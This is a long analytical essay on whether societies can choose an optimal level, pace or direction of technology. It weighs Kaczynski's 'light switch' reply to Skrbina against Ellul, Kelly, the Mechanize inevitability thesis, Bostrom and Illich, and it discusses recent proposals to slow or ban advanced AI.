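# Is there an optimal level of technology, or only a choice between continuing and halting?

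## The 2005 exchange and what the question means

Critics of technology have long argued over whether a society can decide how much technology to have. The philosopher David Skrbina wrote to Ted Kaczynski that "we should seek optimum levels of technology and social order". In a letter dated 3 January 2005, Kaczynski bluntly replied that the search was pointless, because people could only let the technological system go on or destroy it.

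Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a Harvard-educated mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 over 17 years (Alabama Public Radio, 2023). He wrote the letter from prison. Skrbina taught philosophy of technology at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he first wrote to Kaczynski in late 2003 to ask about his ideas, and that he has never condoned the crimes.

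Kaczynski (2022) began his one-paragraph reply, included in *Technological Slavery*, a collection of his writings, by noting that several other correspondents had asked him about an optimal or acceptable level of technology. He answered that "we have only two choices", and compared them to a light switch, which is either on or off. He said the comparison held "with only minor reservations and qualifications" and "at the present point in history". People could let what he called the technoindustrial system run on its present course, in which case technology would "eventually swallow everything". Or they could destroy the system, in which case technology would "find its own level", determined by circumstances beyond anyone's control. He argued that any conclusion about an optimum would be useless, since people would have "no means of applying that conclusion in the real world", and that the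 same was true of any optimal level of social order.

Kaczynski revised some of his letters to Skrbina for later editions, but this passage has the same wording in the 2010 edition of *Technological Slavery*, so he did not add the hedges in a later revision. He did not list his reservations. In referring to the present point in history, he seems to allow that people had more choice earlier or might have more later.

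Kaczynski had described the same two alternatives before the letter. In the second paragraph of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the essay that made him famous in 1995, he wrote that the system "may survive or it may break down". That was a forecast, whereas the letter is about what people can choose. The two are somewhat in tension, because on the page after the light switch passage, Kaczynski remarked that the system would break down eventually in any case, as every earlier civilisation had, though he saw no sign that it was about to. Leaving the switch on would then lead to an "off" that nobody chose, perhaps after technology had consumed a good deal.

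Kaczynski expected some technology to remain after the end of the system, so the "off" position does not mean a world without it. The remaining level would presumably lie between what a modern society has and nothing at all, but his point was that nobody would have chosen it.

He also did not argue that all levels are equally good. Earlier in the same letter he explained that he valued freedom so highly because it was scarce, and that in a society with plenty of freedom and too few physical necessities he might have traded some freedom for them. Economists reason similarly that the value of a little more of something depends on how much one already has. Such reasoning often leads to an interior optimum, a best value somewhere between none and as much as possible. Proof that such an optimum exists would therefore not refute his reply, though evidence that people can aim at a level and hold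 it would count against it.

### Four claims in one reply

The reply combines four claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Technology is one system. It consists of modern technology together with the organisations and habits that run on it, and these depend on each other so closely that, as Kaczynski put it earlier in the letter, it is futile to attack its problems one by one.
2. Nobody can steer it. In a preface of 2007 he wrote that people cannot control, restrain or guide the system's development, or moderate its effects "to any substantial degree". His main reason is that societies which give up power for the sake of human values lose ground to societies that do not.
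3. Only two outcomes are possible: the system continues or it ends. This is the two-choices claim proper.
4. The search for an optimal level is therefore useless.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can steer technology. If that is true, an optimum is of no practical use, however many outcomes are possible. The unity of the system makes the claim more plausible, because a change to one part would disturb the others. But the claim doesn't require unity, since a loose collection of technologies could also be beyond anyone's control, as a market price can be.

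The two-choices claim needs a further premise to explain how people could end a system they cannot control, restrain or guide. Kaczynski evidently thought that breaking something takes less control than steering it. That is often true, but the paragraph about the light switch contains no argument for it.

Kaczynski's conclusion about optima is also narrower than it may seem. In the same correspondence, Skrbina and an unnamed colleague defended a different idea, that people would act "to restrict technology as it becomes necessary". On this view, people suffer from a problem and eventually work out a compromise that reduces the harm to a level most of them accept. Their examples were slavery, political oppression, sanitation and pollution. People can make such corrections without knowing the optimum, just as a driver can brake for a bend without knowing the ideal speed. Showing that an optimum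 cannot be applied therefore does not refute this proposal. Kaczynski had to show that the corrections themselves fail or come too late, and he spent much of his letters of November 2004 and March 2005 trying to do so.

Kaczynski gave no separate argument for extending the reply to social order, but his letter of 23 November 2004 suggests one. He argued there that a modern democracy can get by with mild policing only because enough people follow the rules more or less willingly, so industrial society depends on a discipline of its own. If he was right, a society does not choose its degree of order any more than it chooses its degree of technology. The extension takes up only one sentence, but it matters because anyone who wants to hold technology at a chosen level needs an authority to do so, and the strength of that authority is itself a level of social order.

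### Level, pace and direction

People who argue about an "optimal level" of technology may mean different things by it. In the strict sense, the level is how much technical capability exists. Skrbina seems to have meant it this way, and he later told Hsu that he would defend something like the technology of the year 1200, which people could reach by rolling back the rest over about a century. The date comes from his own theory, which Seng (2016) summarises in a review of *The Metaphysics of Technology*. According to that summary, tools served human purposes until roughly 1200, and technology has since been moving towards a phase in which it will develop for purposes of its own.

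So the two correspondents were closer than the exchange suggests. Skrbina, too, calls technology "semi-autonomous", and *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a critique of Kaczynski, describes Skrbina as very sympathetic to his ideas. But Skrbina thinks people could choose where to stop. According to university course notes titled *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, he answers the objection about living in caves by pointing out that humans have used tools for two million years, and that the question is which level of technology to use. A date does identify a stopping point, but it is a crude way to specify a level of technology because capability is not a single quantity. One can at least imagine a society with medieval transport and modern vaccines.

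Pace is how fast capability grows. A person can want slower growth without a view on where growth should end. Direction is which kinds of technology grow, and it can change while the overall pace stays the same.

Each of these can apply to technology as a whole or to one technology. Suppose all states agree to give up one weapon, such as a nerve gas, and carry on with everything else. That agreement sets the level of the gas at zero, but states could also have tried to limit it in other ways.

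| What the policy sets | For the nerve gas | For technology as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Level | No state keeps any, or each keeps no more than a fixed stock | Society stops at the tools of some period, as Skrbina proposes |
| Pace | States limit testing, so that new versions come slowly | Taxes or rules slow invention in every field |
| Direction | Chemists may develop protective gear and antidotes but not the gas | Governments move research money from arms to medicine |

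The agreement to give up the gas halts that one technology completely, but it only partly limits technology as a whole, because other development continues. One person could therefore cite it as proof that only complete halts work, and another as proof that societies can limit technology by degrees, and they would not yet have disagreed. They would first have to say whether they mean limits on a single technology or on technology as a whole.

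Kaczynski was aware of the distinction. In the 2007 preface he granted that people can decide what to do with "a particular item of technology" at a given time, but he denied that anyone controls technology's "overall development" and its long-term consequences for society. The agreement on nerve gas is therefore not a counterexample to his view, or at most it is one of his minor reservations. Such agreements would be a counterexample if there were enough of them, or if one were important enough, to change where technology as a whole is heading. He did not say how many or how important they would have to be. He could hardly have given an exact figure, but without a rough one, almost no evidence could refute his claim.

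The choice between all and nothing can also arise within a single technology. Instead of giving up nerve gas, states might agree that each may keep a few hundred shells. That would be graded governance, which means policy that sets limits by degree, through caps, delays, licences or rules for some uses. Perhaps such a cap would soon collapse and only a total ban would last. Someone could believe this about nerve gas and still think people can govern technology as a whole well by banning a few things and permitting the rest.

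People also disagree about what makes a level "optimal". In the letter of 23 November 2004, Kaczynski rejected the usual measure of a high standard of living. He measured it by open spaces, forests and clear-flowing streams, and concluded that living standards were falling fast. Someone who measures it by infant deaths or years of life would choose a different level. This disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that people can choose a level, and it makes it harder to agree on a target. It matters less for proposals about pace or a single weapon, since people with very different ideals can agree that a particular technology is dangerous or arriving too fast.

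### Why AI has revived the question

In the debate about artificial intelligence, compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It matters here because regulators can measure it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar outline a bill for the US Congress that would also apply the term to systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

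In 2026 many people who build AI began asking for something Kaczynski thought impossible, a deliberate limit on a technology they intend to keep developing. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. They feared that AI's capabilities would outrun human control while competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress that would "still seem fast", and the heads of rival companies agreed, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. These proposals concern the pace of AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes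 a limit on its level, a permanent ban on superintelligence, along with a pause on advanced AI until a regulator has set rules. In November Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs with exceptions for narrow models, which would also change the direction of AI. Like the agreement on nerve gas, all these proposals would let the rest of technology continue. Critics have raised doubts close to Kaczynski's own. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points to competing incentives that could make a slowdown unlikely. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection is less to the level of technology than to the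 level of social order needed to keep it there.

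## The case that there is no middle course

Some opponents of technology and some of its enthusiasts agree that nobody steers it. Kaczynski believed that the technological system would end human freedom unless people ended the system. Several writers and entrepreneurs describe the system's growth in much the same way, but welcome it. The two sides disagree about which choices exist, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems for the claim that we can only continue or halt.

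Kaczynski never set out his argument in one place. In the foreword to his collected writings, *Forward to Technological Slavery*, he called the book unorganised and regretted not having had time to rewrite it. Readers have to piece it together, mostly from his letters to Skrbina and from *Industrial Society and Its Future*.

### Nobody chose to settle the Americas

In a letter of 12 October 2004, Kaczynski argued that "objective" factors usually decide the long-run course of history, whatever people intend. His example was the first settlement of the Americas. Hunting bands lived at the eastern tip of Siberia, and a land bridge across what is now the Bering Strait connected them to good land in western Alaska. Any one band could have chosen not to cross, but sooner or later another would have. In his view, the settlement was therefore inevitable, even though everyone who took part acted by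 choice.

He did not think history was rigidly determined. If people had been able to cross for only fifty or a hundred years, he wrote, a single band's decision might have settled whether Columbus found anyone in the Americas. Even then, the band would only have been trying to reach the next patch of good land.

The example works because many bands could cross independently, only one had to succeed, and they had plenty of time. If all three conditions hold for a technology, one party's restraint changes little, but otherwise the conclusion doesn't follow. Anyone able to guard the land bridge could have kept the Americas empty, and a technology is more like a guarded bridge than an open one if only a few parties can build it, using equipment that others can see.

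Kaczynski accepted that people often achieve a particular aim. The Soviet Communists industrialised quickly and reduced inequality, for example, but the society they built was very different from the one the Bolsheviks had wanted. Apart from modest reforms, he thought people could get what they intended for a whole society in only three ways. They can prolong an existing order through competent government, extend it to new territory, or cause or hasten its breakdown.

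The possibility of hastening a breakdown gives a reason, missing from the paragraph about the light switch, to think that people could end a system they cannot steer. On 5 April 2005, Kaczynski added to this argument by comparing the economy of eighteenth-century Europe to a hydra, a simple animal that regrows from its pieces, and the modern economy to a mammal, which dies if one vital organ fails. He guessed that a collapse in the eighteenth century would have delayed the Industrial Revolution by a few decades, while a collapse now might last. This also clarifies the phrase "at the present point in history" in his reply about optimum levels. Kaczynski wrote that reform had never been viable and that only now was it realistic to think of changing course at all, so the phrase does not mean that people once had more choices.

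### Competition, and an exception in Western Europe

The argument depends on what Kaczynski called "natural selection" among societies, in which groups with the traits best suited to surviving and spreading will survive and spread. He admitted in the October letter that this is a tautology, but it becomes informative once one adds that weaker societies copy stronger ones. He quoted an encyclopaedia article on the spread of farming, according to which the neighbours of farming societies could submit to conquest, take up farming themselves or retreat to marginal land. A practice that brings power can therefore spread even if nobody prefers the life that comes with it. By March 2005 he was using this as an argument against reform.

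Kaczynski saw that the principle could mislead if people applied it carelessly, and he gave a counterexample. For centuries, readiness for war benefited Western European states, because those that fought well gained land. By 2004 it no longer did, because Western Europeans had come to regard war among themselves as unacceptable, and any state that started one would have had to fight all the others. He concluded that human will can be a "selective force". He even found it conceivable that a worldwide consensus could abolish war in the same way, without a world government, since no competitor would be left outside that consensus.

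That is a large concession, because the people of Western Europe changed what selection rewarded while remaining subject to it. The method is not specific to war. If enough states were ready to punish any state that built a forbidden technology, a state would lose more than it gained by building it, and competition would help keep the limit in place. So selection among societies does not by itself rule out a middle course.

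Kaczynski answered that Western Europe's peace was one more step in a process thousands of years old, in which small political units merge into larger and stronger ones. Western Europe still had to arm against outsiders, and its unity made it more formidable in war. He also thought a worldwide consensus against war was very hard to reach. Outside Western Europe, efforts to end war had achieved little since the League of Nations, and guerrillas and terrorists might keep fighting even if every government opposed them.

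These are good reasons to expect such agreements to be rare and imperfect. But the merging of political units also makes agreements easier to reach, because fewer parties have to agree. In a later essay, *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), Kaczynski applied selection to systems nested inside larger systems, as individuals belong to bands and bands to tribes. By that argument, organisations within a united world would keep competing. They probably would, though governments have much more practice restraining companies than restraining each other.

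### Parts that come together and steps that nobody can undo

The manifesto reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, based on how the parts of a society depend on each other. Kaczynski stated five principles of history. The first is that a small change to a long-term trend soon fades, as when bribery returns after a campaign against corruption ends. The second is that a change big enough to last alters the whole society. The third is that nobody can predict how, from which he drew the last two: nobody can design a new society on paper, and so people do not choose the form of society they live in.

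Here he came closest to deriving the two-choices claim, since the principles leave no room for a change that is both lasting and limited. But he presented them as "rules of thumb" with exceptions. The corruption example also suggests that a trend that recovers from a single push may still give way to steady pressure, which most regulation is meant to apply. A one-off campaign fades because the reformers relax, but a permanent auditor doesn't have to.

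Kaczynski argued that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad. His example was medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. He also thought that if doctors cured diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it would have as many children as anyone else, the genes would spread, and society would eventually turn to eugenics or genetic engineering. In his view, a code of medical ethics would only let whoever wrote it impose their values on everyone else's genes. A complete ban on engineering human beings would protect freedom, but he was sure that no technological society would ever apply one.

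The example shows that a desirable technology needs a broad base, but not that this base must come with every undesirable technology. Hospitals need chemistry but not nerve gas. Where a harmful technology supports little else, people can give it up without losing much. Kaczynski had a stronger case where other things depend on the harmful one. In his letter of 17 March 2005, he argued that seriously limiting manipulative advertising would conflict with American free-speech law, take away the news media's income and probably cut consumption enough to hurt the economy.

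The manifesto's most persuasive example is the car. When cars first appeared, nobody had to own one, and people who walked lost nothing. Then traffic grew and cities spread out until most people needed a car to reach work or the shops, and even those who walked had to wait at traffic lights. Kaczynski thought this pattern was common. In his account, people accept each new device because it looks desirable when considered alone. They and the economy come to depend on it, and they can then get rid of it only by adopting something more advanced.

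Kaczynski compared technology and freedom to two neighbours who start with equal amounts of land. The stronger neighbour demands a piece of the other's land, settles for half of what he asked for, and later returns with a new demand. After enough compromises, the stronger neighbour owns everything. Kaczynski also used the comparison to explain why he wanted to end the system and not just reduce it. If the strong neighbour falls ill and the weak one merely takes his land back, the weak one will lose it again once the strong one recovers.

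This argument rests on Kaczynski's claim that laws and customs all break down eventually, while a technical advance lasts as long as the civilisation does. A barrier against genetic engineering would therefore have to hold for ever, because the technology could be adopted whenever the barrier failed. He also argued that researchers persist longer than their opponents, because researchers work for rewards, while opponents work to prevent a harm and tend to relax after a victory.

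This is a serious reason to expect limits to erode, but it depends on every round going the same way, which has to be checked against the historical record. The rate of erosion matters too. A limit that fails after fifty years has still governed the technology for that long, which matters a good deal to people who wanted the time for something else.

### The debt to Ellul

Much of this goes back to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist whose book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954. Ellul wrote about "technique", by which he meant all the methods that people choose for their efficiency, in offices and armies as well as factories. He called technique autonomous because, in his view, people adopt whichever method is measurably more efficient, and moral or political objections carry little weight. He also regarded technique as a single whole whose good and bad effects nobody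 can separate. Kaczynski made a similar claim in the manifesto when he wrote that the system is guided "not by ideology but by technical necessity".

Kaczynski mainly added an emphasis on competition. Ellul thought efficiency wins because people have come to judge everything by it, while Kaczynski thought it wins because groups that judge by anything else lose. The difference affects whether the situation could ever change. The Society Pages' *A Review of Kevin Kelly's What Technology Wants* attributes to Ellul the view that technique has always been a force in history but has only recently overcome the institutions that opposed it. If institutions once held technique back, they might conceivably do so again. Kaczynski's account has no such earlier period, because he thought selection among groups had operated for thousands of years. Yet he was the more hopeful of the two. As he remembered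 Ellul's *Autopsy of Revolution*, Ellul saw at most a minimal chance of saving human freedom and dignity.

### Seventeen reasons against reform

Skrbina and his colleague expected people to restrict technology when it began to harm them. Kaczynski replied on 17 March 2005 with seventeen reasons why such attempts would fail. The reasons overlap a good deal, and most fit under six headings.

| Obstacle | Kaczynski's reasoning, with some of his examples |
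|---|---|
| Competition | Societies that put human values before efficiency lose ground. A reform that leaves this pressure in place treats only symptoms. |
| Conflict between system and people | Meaningful reform happens only where both gain. Sanitation improved because epidemics harm the system too, but work stayed unsatisfying because independent artisans would be less efficient. |
| Harm recognised too late | The chemist Svante Arrhenius predicted the greenhouse effect in 1896, and nobody acted until it was too late to avoid many of the consequences. Often nobody knows the cause of a harm, as with rising rates of mental illness. |
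| The commons problem | A person who gives up driving suffers the inconvenience and changes nothing. Most people take the easiest path, and after long failure they stop trying. |
| Shifting norms | People come to accept what earlier generations would have found intolerable. The English and Americans once kept their police weak on purpose, to protect their freedom. |
| Interdependence | Nobody can make a major change to one thing alone, and new problems arrive faster than people can solve the old ones. |

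He finished by challenging the two men to name even one society in history that had solved problems this numerous and serious by piecemeal reform.

Some of these obstacles only make reform slow or difficult, which a supporter of graded governance could easily accept. Kaczynski illustrated the commons problem with taxation. Everyone is better off if everyone pays, but each person would prefer to keep the money, so, he noted, payment has to be compulsory. Yet governments routinely solve this problem by enforcing payment. The commons problem is much harder to solve between states, because nobody has the authority to compel them, and there his case again rests on competition.

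The objection that people would respond too late is better, because it applies directly to a plan to wait until harm appears. It is weaker against a plan to act in advance, though Kaczynski doubted that people have the foresight for one. Its strength also depends heavily on the technology, since smog gives plenty of warning, while an artificial organism that escapes from a laboratory may give none. On global warming, he thought people could at best hope to keep the effect "within certain limits", which would be a middle course, and he wasn't sure they could manage even that.

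The argument from shifting norms depends on a standard of value. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen objects to the standards Kaczynski used. In his letters, Kaczynski counted only the freedom to do things with serious practical consequences as important. He considered the freedom to choose one's religion, travels, books and sexual partners minor. He wrote in November 2004 that even if the system cured most mental disorders, cleaned up the environment and solved all its other problems, it would leave each person powerless and dependent, like a well-kept pet. By that measure, no reform could succeed. Someone who cares more about health, safety or freedom of belief could find reforms that worked in the same record. Moen's objection therefore weakens the claim that reform always fails, but not the argument from competition, since a society can lose to a rival whatever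 its values are.

Kaczynski also conceded more about pace than his light switch comparison implies. In a letter of 29 August 2004 he wrote that slowing biotechnology would make a biological catastrophe less likely in the meantime, and in a note to a later letter he concluded that on the whole it would be best to try to slow it. He must therefore have believed that people can influence the pace of one field, at least for a while.

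### Slavery, democracy, sanitation and pollution

On 23 November 2004, Kaczynski went through the four examples of successful reform that Skrbina and his colleague had offered, drawing on what he had written about democracy in October. He argued that people had known the remedy for political oppression since ancient Athens, and that Cossacks and buccaneers had also elected their leaders. Yet elected government stayed rare until the Industrial Revolution. Others then began to copy Britain and the United States because those two countries were rich and powerful, just as people had admired fascism until it was defeated in war. The change took more than two thousand years and a great deal of violence. He acknowledged that the Netherlands and Sweden had become democratic peacefully, and that Singapore had grown rich without democracy, so other features of modern culture might explain the economic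 success.

He likewise thought that the humanitarian campaigns against slavery were real but would have achieved little if slave economies had been more efficient than industrial ones. In a note on Brazil, which abolished slavery in 1888, he listed fear of revolts, the inefficiency of slavery, British pressure and a liberal movement, and traced all but the fear of revolts to inefficiency. British pressure counted, he argued, because Britain owed some of its power to an economy without slaves. But Britain's wealth explains only why the pressure worked, not why the British used their power against slavery in particular. In another note he quoted an encyclopaedia's statement that the fate of slavery in most of the world "depended on the British abolition movement". He did have a reply, which was that most of the English were glad in 1861 when the slaveholding South seemed likely to win its independence,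 because its departure would weaken a rival power.

Kaczynski said a solution to sanitation problems was to be expected because the interests of the system and of human beings had coincided. Where those interests conflict, he argued, people have to give way. A gravestone sculptor in his forties had written to him after a laser-guided machine made his skills worthless, and Kaczynski asked what the solution to that was. He thought the system had dealt with visible pollution, such as smog and stinking rivers, while mercury pollution, industrial chemicals in the Arctic and global warming got worse.

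Kaczynski's strongest point is that if today's dangers take as long to solve as slavery did, the solution will come too late. His rule that reform works only when it suits the system is weaker. He can say that any reform that succeeded must have suited the system and any that failed must not have. Unless someone can tell in advance which reforms suit the system, no outcome counts against the rule.

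In the manifesto, Kaczynski granted that a rational plan might one day settle environmental problems, because solving them is in the system's long-term interest. By the same reasoning, so is limiting any technology that could wreck the system. His rule therefore leaves room for limits on the most catastrophic technologies, although he would have answered that nuclear weapons, his "star exhibit", were still there. It leaves much less room for protecting freedom and the independence of small groups, which he thought the system had every reason to reduce.

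### People who welcome the same conclusion

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "technium" for all technology as one connected system. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, a post on his blog The Technium, he agreed with Kaczynski that this system is more like an organism than a collection of gadgets, and that it "transcends human actions and desires". Boing Boing (2009) stressed that the title referred to Kaczynski's description of technology, not to his murders.

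Kelly then made the same argument in a book, *What Technology Wants*. According to a passage in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*, he quoted Kaczynski's manifesto at length because he had found no better statement of the view that the trouble lies in the whole system and not in single inventions. But he rejected Kaczynski's remedy, writing that the collapse of civilisation would kill billions of people and that nobody else wants to live in the small, smoky shack Kaczynski offered as paradise. So Kelly accepts most of Kaczynski's account of how technology behaves, but would keep the system running because he thinks life is better that way. The reviewer in American Scientist called the idea that technology has its own agenda dangerous, since anyone who believes it will see little point in regulation. That objection is to the effects of believing the idea and does not show that the idea is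 false.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect machines to replace human workers completely, because tools that only assist people will lose to machines that need no people. The only real choice, they say, is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

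They discuss the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do almost the same job for a similar price. Human cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation without it proves little. They think the cases that matter are technologies with no good substitute and a quick, overwhelming payoff. They expect attempts to block such technologies to fail, as happened when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and smugglers took the designs abroad, and when the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

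But Barnett and colleagues add that it may be possible to delay such a technology or regulate its use. This conflicts with Kaczynski's view that people might manage to stop the whole system but could not hold it at a middle setting. Barnett and colleagues think people cannot stop it but may manage some middle settings, at least in pace and in rules of use. If both sides were right about what is impossible, people could neither stop technology nor govern it by degrees. However, each side accepts that what the other rules out may be possible, and their agreement that nobody is in control gives less support than it seemed to for the claim that there are only two choices.

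In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago asks why people who think their cause is inevitable need to recruit engineers for it. The criticism is not quite fair, since a person can reasonably want to hasten something that will happen anyway. Mechanize's founders do want to hasten it, partly because they expect AI to produce cures that would extend billions of lives, but that argument makes sense only if people can choose the pace.

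### What simultaneous invention shows

The best evidence for inevitability is that different people keep inventing the same thing at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a catalogue of such cases. According to Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for inventions and discoveries made between 1420 and 1901, and found, for instance, five men with a claim to have invented the steamboat. Mechanize's founders add other cases. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on 14 February 1876.

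In a passage that The Living Library reproduces, Kelly concludes that once the supporting technology exists, the next step will follow: "If inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will." He makes an exception for details such as the exact circuit of a microphone. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton used the catalogue to test whether inventors are interchangeable and found that they more or less are.

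This argument resembles the Bering land bridge example, with inventors in place of hunting bands, and it has the same limits. There is good evidence that removing one inventor changes little, but much less evidence about removing the conditions that all the inventors share. Hall and Héroult, for example, drew on the same published chemistry, and each expected that someone would want cheap aluminium. A government that refuses a patent to one inventor will not stop the others. An agreement that cuts off money, materials or customers everywhere would affect all of them, and the catalogue contains no test of that. Ogburn and Thomas could also list only things that somebody did invent, so we cannot tell from their list how many possible inventions people missed, or for how long.

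The gaps can be very long. Drago points out that the Greeks had a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Romans made a concrete that later builders could not reproduce for almost two thousand years. These cases count against Barnett and colleagues, who think inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They count less against Kaczynski, who said only that advances are permanent within a given civilisation, since the civilisation that made Roman concrete fell.

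Inventing a technology also does not guarantee that people will use it. On The Technium, Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". In the trivial sense, every possible device is inevitable, because some tinkerer will eventually build a jetpack or a cat that glows in the dark. In the more substantial sense, a technology is inevitable only if it comes into general use, and few do. Drago's example is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on children's toys but did not use for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, and Drago answers that people could have pushed them.

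Some technologies, though, are dangerous even if they are never widely adopted. Unlike a single jetpack, a single copy of an engineered plague might kill millions of people. The argument from simultaneous invention is most worrying for these technologies, because the gap between invention and wide adoption offers little protection when one user can harm everyone.

Drago's main charge is that nobody could prove the Mechanize thesis wrong. If people fail to develop a technology, Mechanize's founders can always say that the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The charge is only partly right, because people can often judge beforehand whether a technology meets the founders' condition of a quick and overwhelming advantage with no good substitute. If many states gave up a technology that met it, that would refute the thesis. But the founders do treat the advantage and the substitutes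 as fixed, and both can change. Drago notes that renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it for years. This deliberately built substitute has made it cheaper to give up coal. The advantage can change too, as it did for war in Western Europe. In a related criticism of the essay, Kulveit argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity is poorly coordinated today but could become better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its way among technologies.

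The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls his more careful version the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could give them. Bostrom leaves open that these efforts might cease, through a catastrophe or a lasting halt, and in that respect his conjecture resembles Kaczynski's switch.

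Bostrom's conjecture is otherwise a much weaker claim, because it concerns broad capabilities rather than particular devices and sets no date. It is compatible with a three-hundred-year ban, and with any order of invention, such as vaccines long before the weapons they protect against. Bostrom has argued that people should try to influence that order. The conjecture does count against the hope that people can forgo an important capability forever while research in general continues. But it gives no reason to think they cannot postpone one beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive.

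## The case for a level worth stopping at

Kaczynski thought that nobody could use an answer to the question of how much technology is best. Four writers nevertheless tried to give one, at least roughly. The social critic Ivan Illich and the economists E. F. Schumacher and Herman Daly did so in the 1970s. The fourth is Skrbina. Illich wanted a ceiling on power and speed, Schumacher on the cost of equipment per job, Daly on the materials and energy an economy uses up, and Skrbina on the whole set of tools.

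### Illich's two watersheds

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) argued that modern institutions pass two turning points, which he called watersheds. At the first, people apply new knowledge to a clear problem and can measure the improvement. At the second, the institution begins to defeat its own purpose, and if it keeps growing it threatens society. He used the word "tools" for schools and hospitals as well as machines.

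His main example was medicine. He dated its first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. He dated the second to the mid-1950s, when he thought medicine had begun to create new kinds of disease. He mentioned drug-resistant microbes, prenatal damage from X-rays, and the growing cost of keeping very sick people alive on machines. In his account, the benefit of each extra bit of medicine shrank first, and then the harm grew until more medicine meant more suffering for more people. He said his argument did not strictly depend on the two dates.

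The second date matters more than Illich allowed, because people who want to stop at a watershed have to know when they are reaching it. He wrote that society has no quantitative standard for adding up harms such as loneliness, illusion and social control. By the measures that do exist, he was probably wrong about medicine. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by about nine years since 1955, partly because of better treatment of heart disease and high blood pressure. He may still have been right about some care at the end of life, but that would be a reason to limit only that part of medicine.

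### A car that goes five miles an hour

Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, applied the same idea to transport, where he could use numbers. The typical American man, he wrote, devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. He drove it, sat in it in traffic, parked it and looked for it, and he worked to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travelled 7,500 miles:

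7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours = about 4.7 miles per hour

A person on foot manages three or four miles an hour. Illich left out the time that drivers spend in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, which would lower their average speed further. He wrote that people in countries without a transport industry travelled about as fast on foot, and that walking took only 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time, compared with 28 per cent for traffic in a rich country.

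The driver travels much further than the walker, even if their speeds are similar. If 28 per cent corresponds to 1,600 hours, then 3 to 8 per cent is roughly 170 to 460 hours. At four miles an hour, that is between 700 and 1,800 miles a year, at most a quarter of what the driver covers. Comparing speeds therefore settles little unless we know what the extra miles are worth. A driver may use them to reach a better job or see distant friends. Illich thought most of them were forced on people, because motorways push homes, shops and clinics further apart. Kaczynski later used the car similarly, to show how an optional device becomes a necessity.

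The 1,600 hours also look too high. If the driver averaged 25 miles an hour, including stops, his 7,500 miles would take 300 hours, leaving 1,300 for parking and earning the money to pay for the car. That is close to two-thirds of a 2,000-hour working year, and few people spend close to two-thirds of their pay on a car. If the car took a fifth of his pay, or 400 hours of work, and parking and errands took another 100 hours, the total would be 800 hours and the speed about 9 miles an hour. That is twice Illich's figure, though still no faster than an unhurried cyclist. Illich admitted that there was little research on how vehicles affect people's use of time.

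A further difficulty is that the answer depends on the driver's wage. Let *s* be the car's speed on the road, *c* its cost per mile and *w* the driver's hourly pay. Leaving out parking, the effective speed *v* is given by

1/*v* = 1/*s* + *c*/*w*

The first term on the right is the time it takes to drive a mile, and the second is the time it takes to earn the money for it. With the figures above, *v* is about 11 miles an hour, and it rises to 15 if the driver's pay doubles. The speed at which cars start to waste time therefore varies from person to person. A contributor to Resilience who did a similar calculation in the 1980s found that not having a car saved time, but a surgeon with a long commute might have found the opposite.

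Illich could accept this, because his main complaint was about fairness. A fast vehicle saves time for people whose hours are expensive, while everyone else lives with the roads, the traffic and the longer distances. In Bombay, he wrote, the few people who owned cars held up thousands of bicycles and pedicabs. He called the effect a "net transfer of life-time" from slow travellers to fast ones. This complaint would still hold even if the 1,600-hour figure were considerably wrong.

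### A speed limit at the pace of a bicycle

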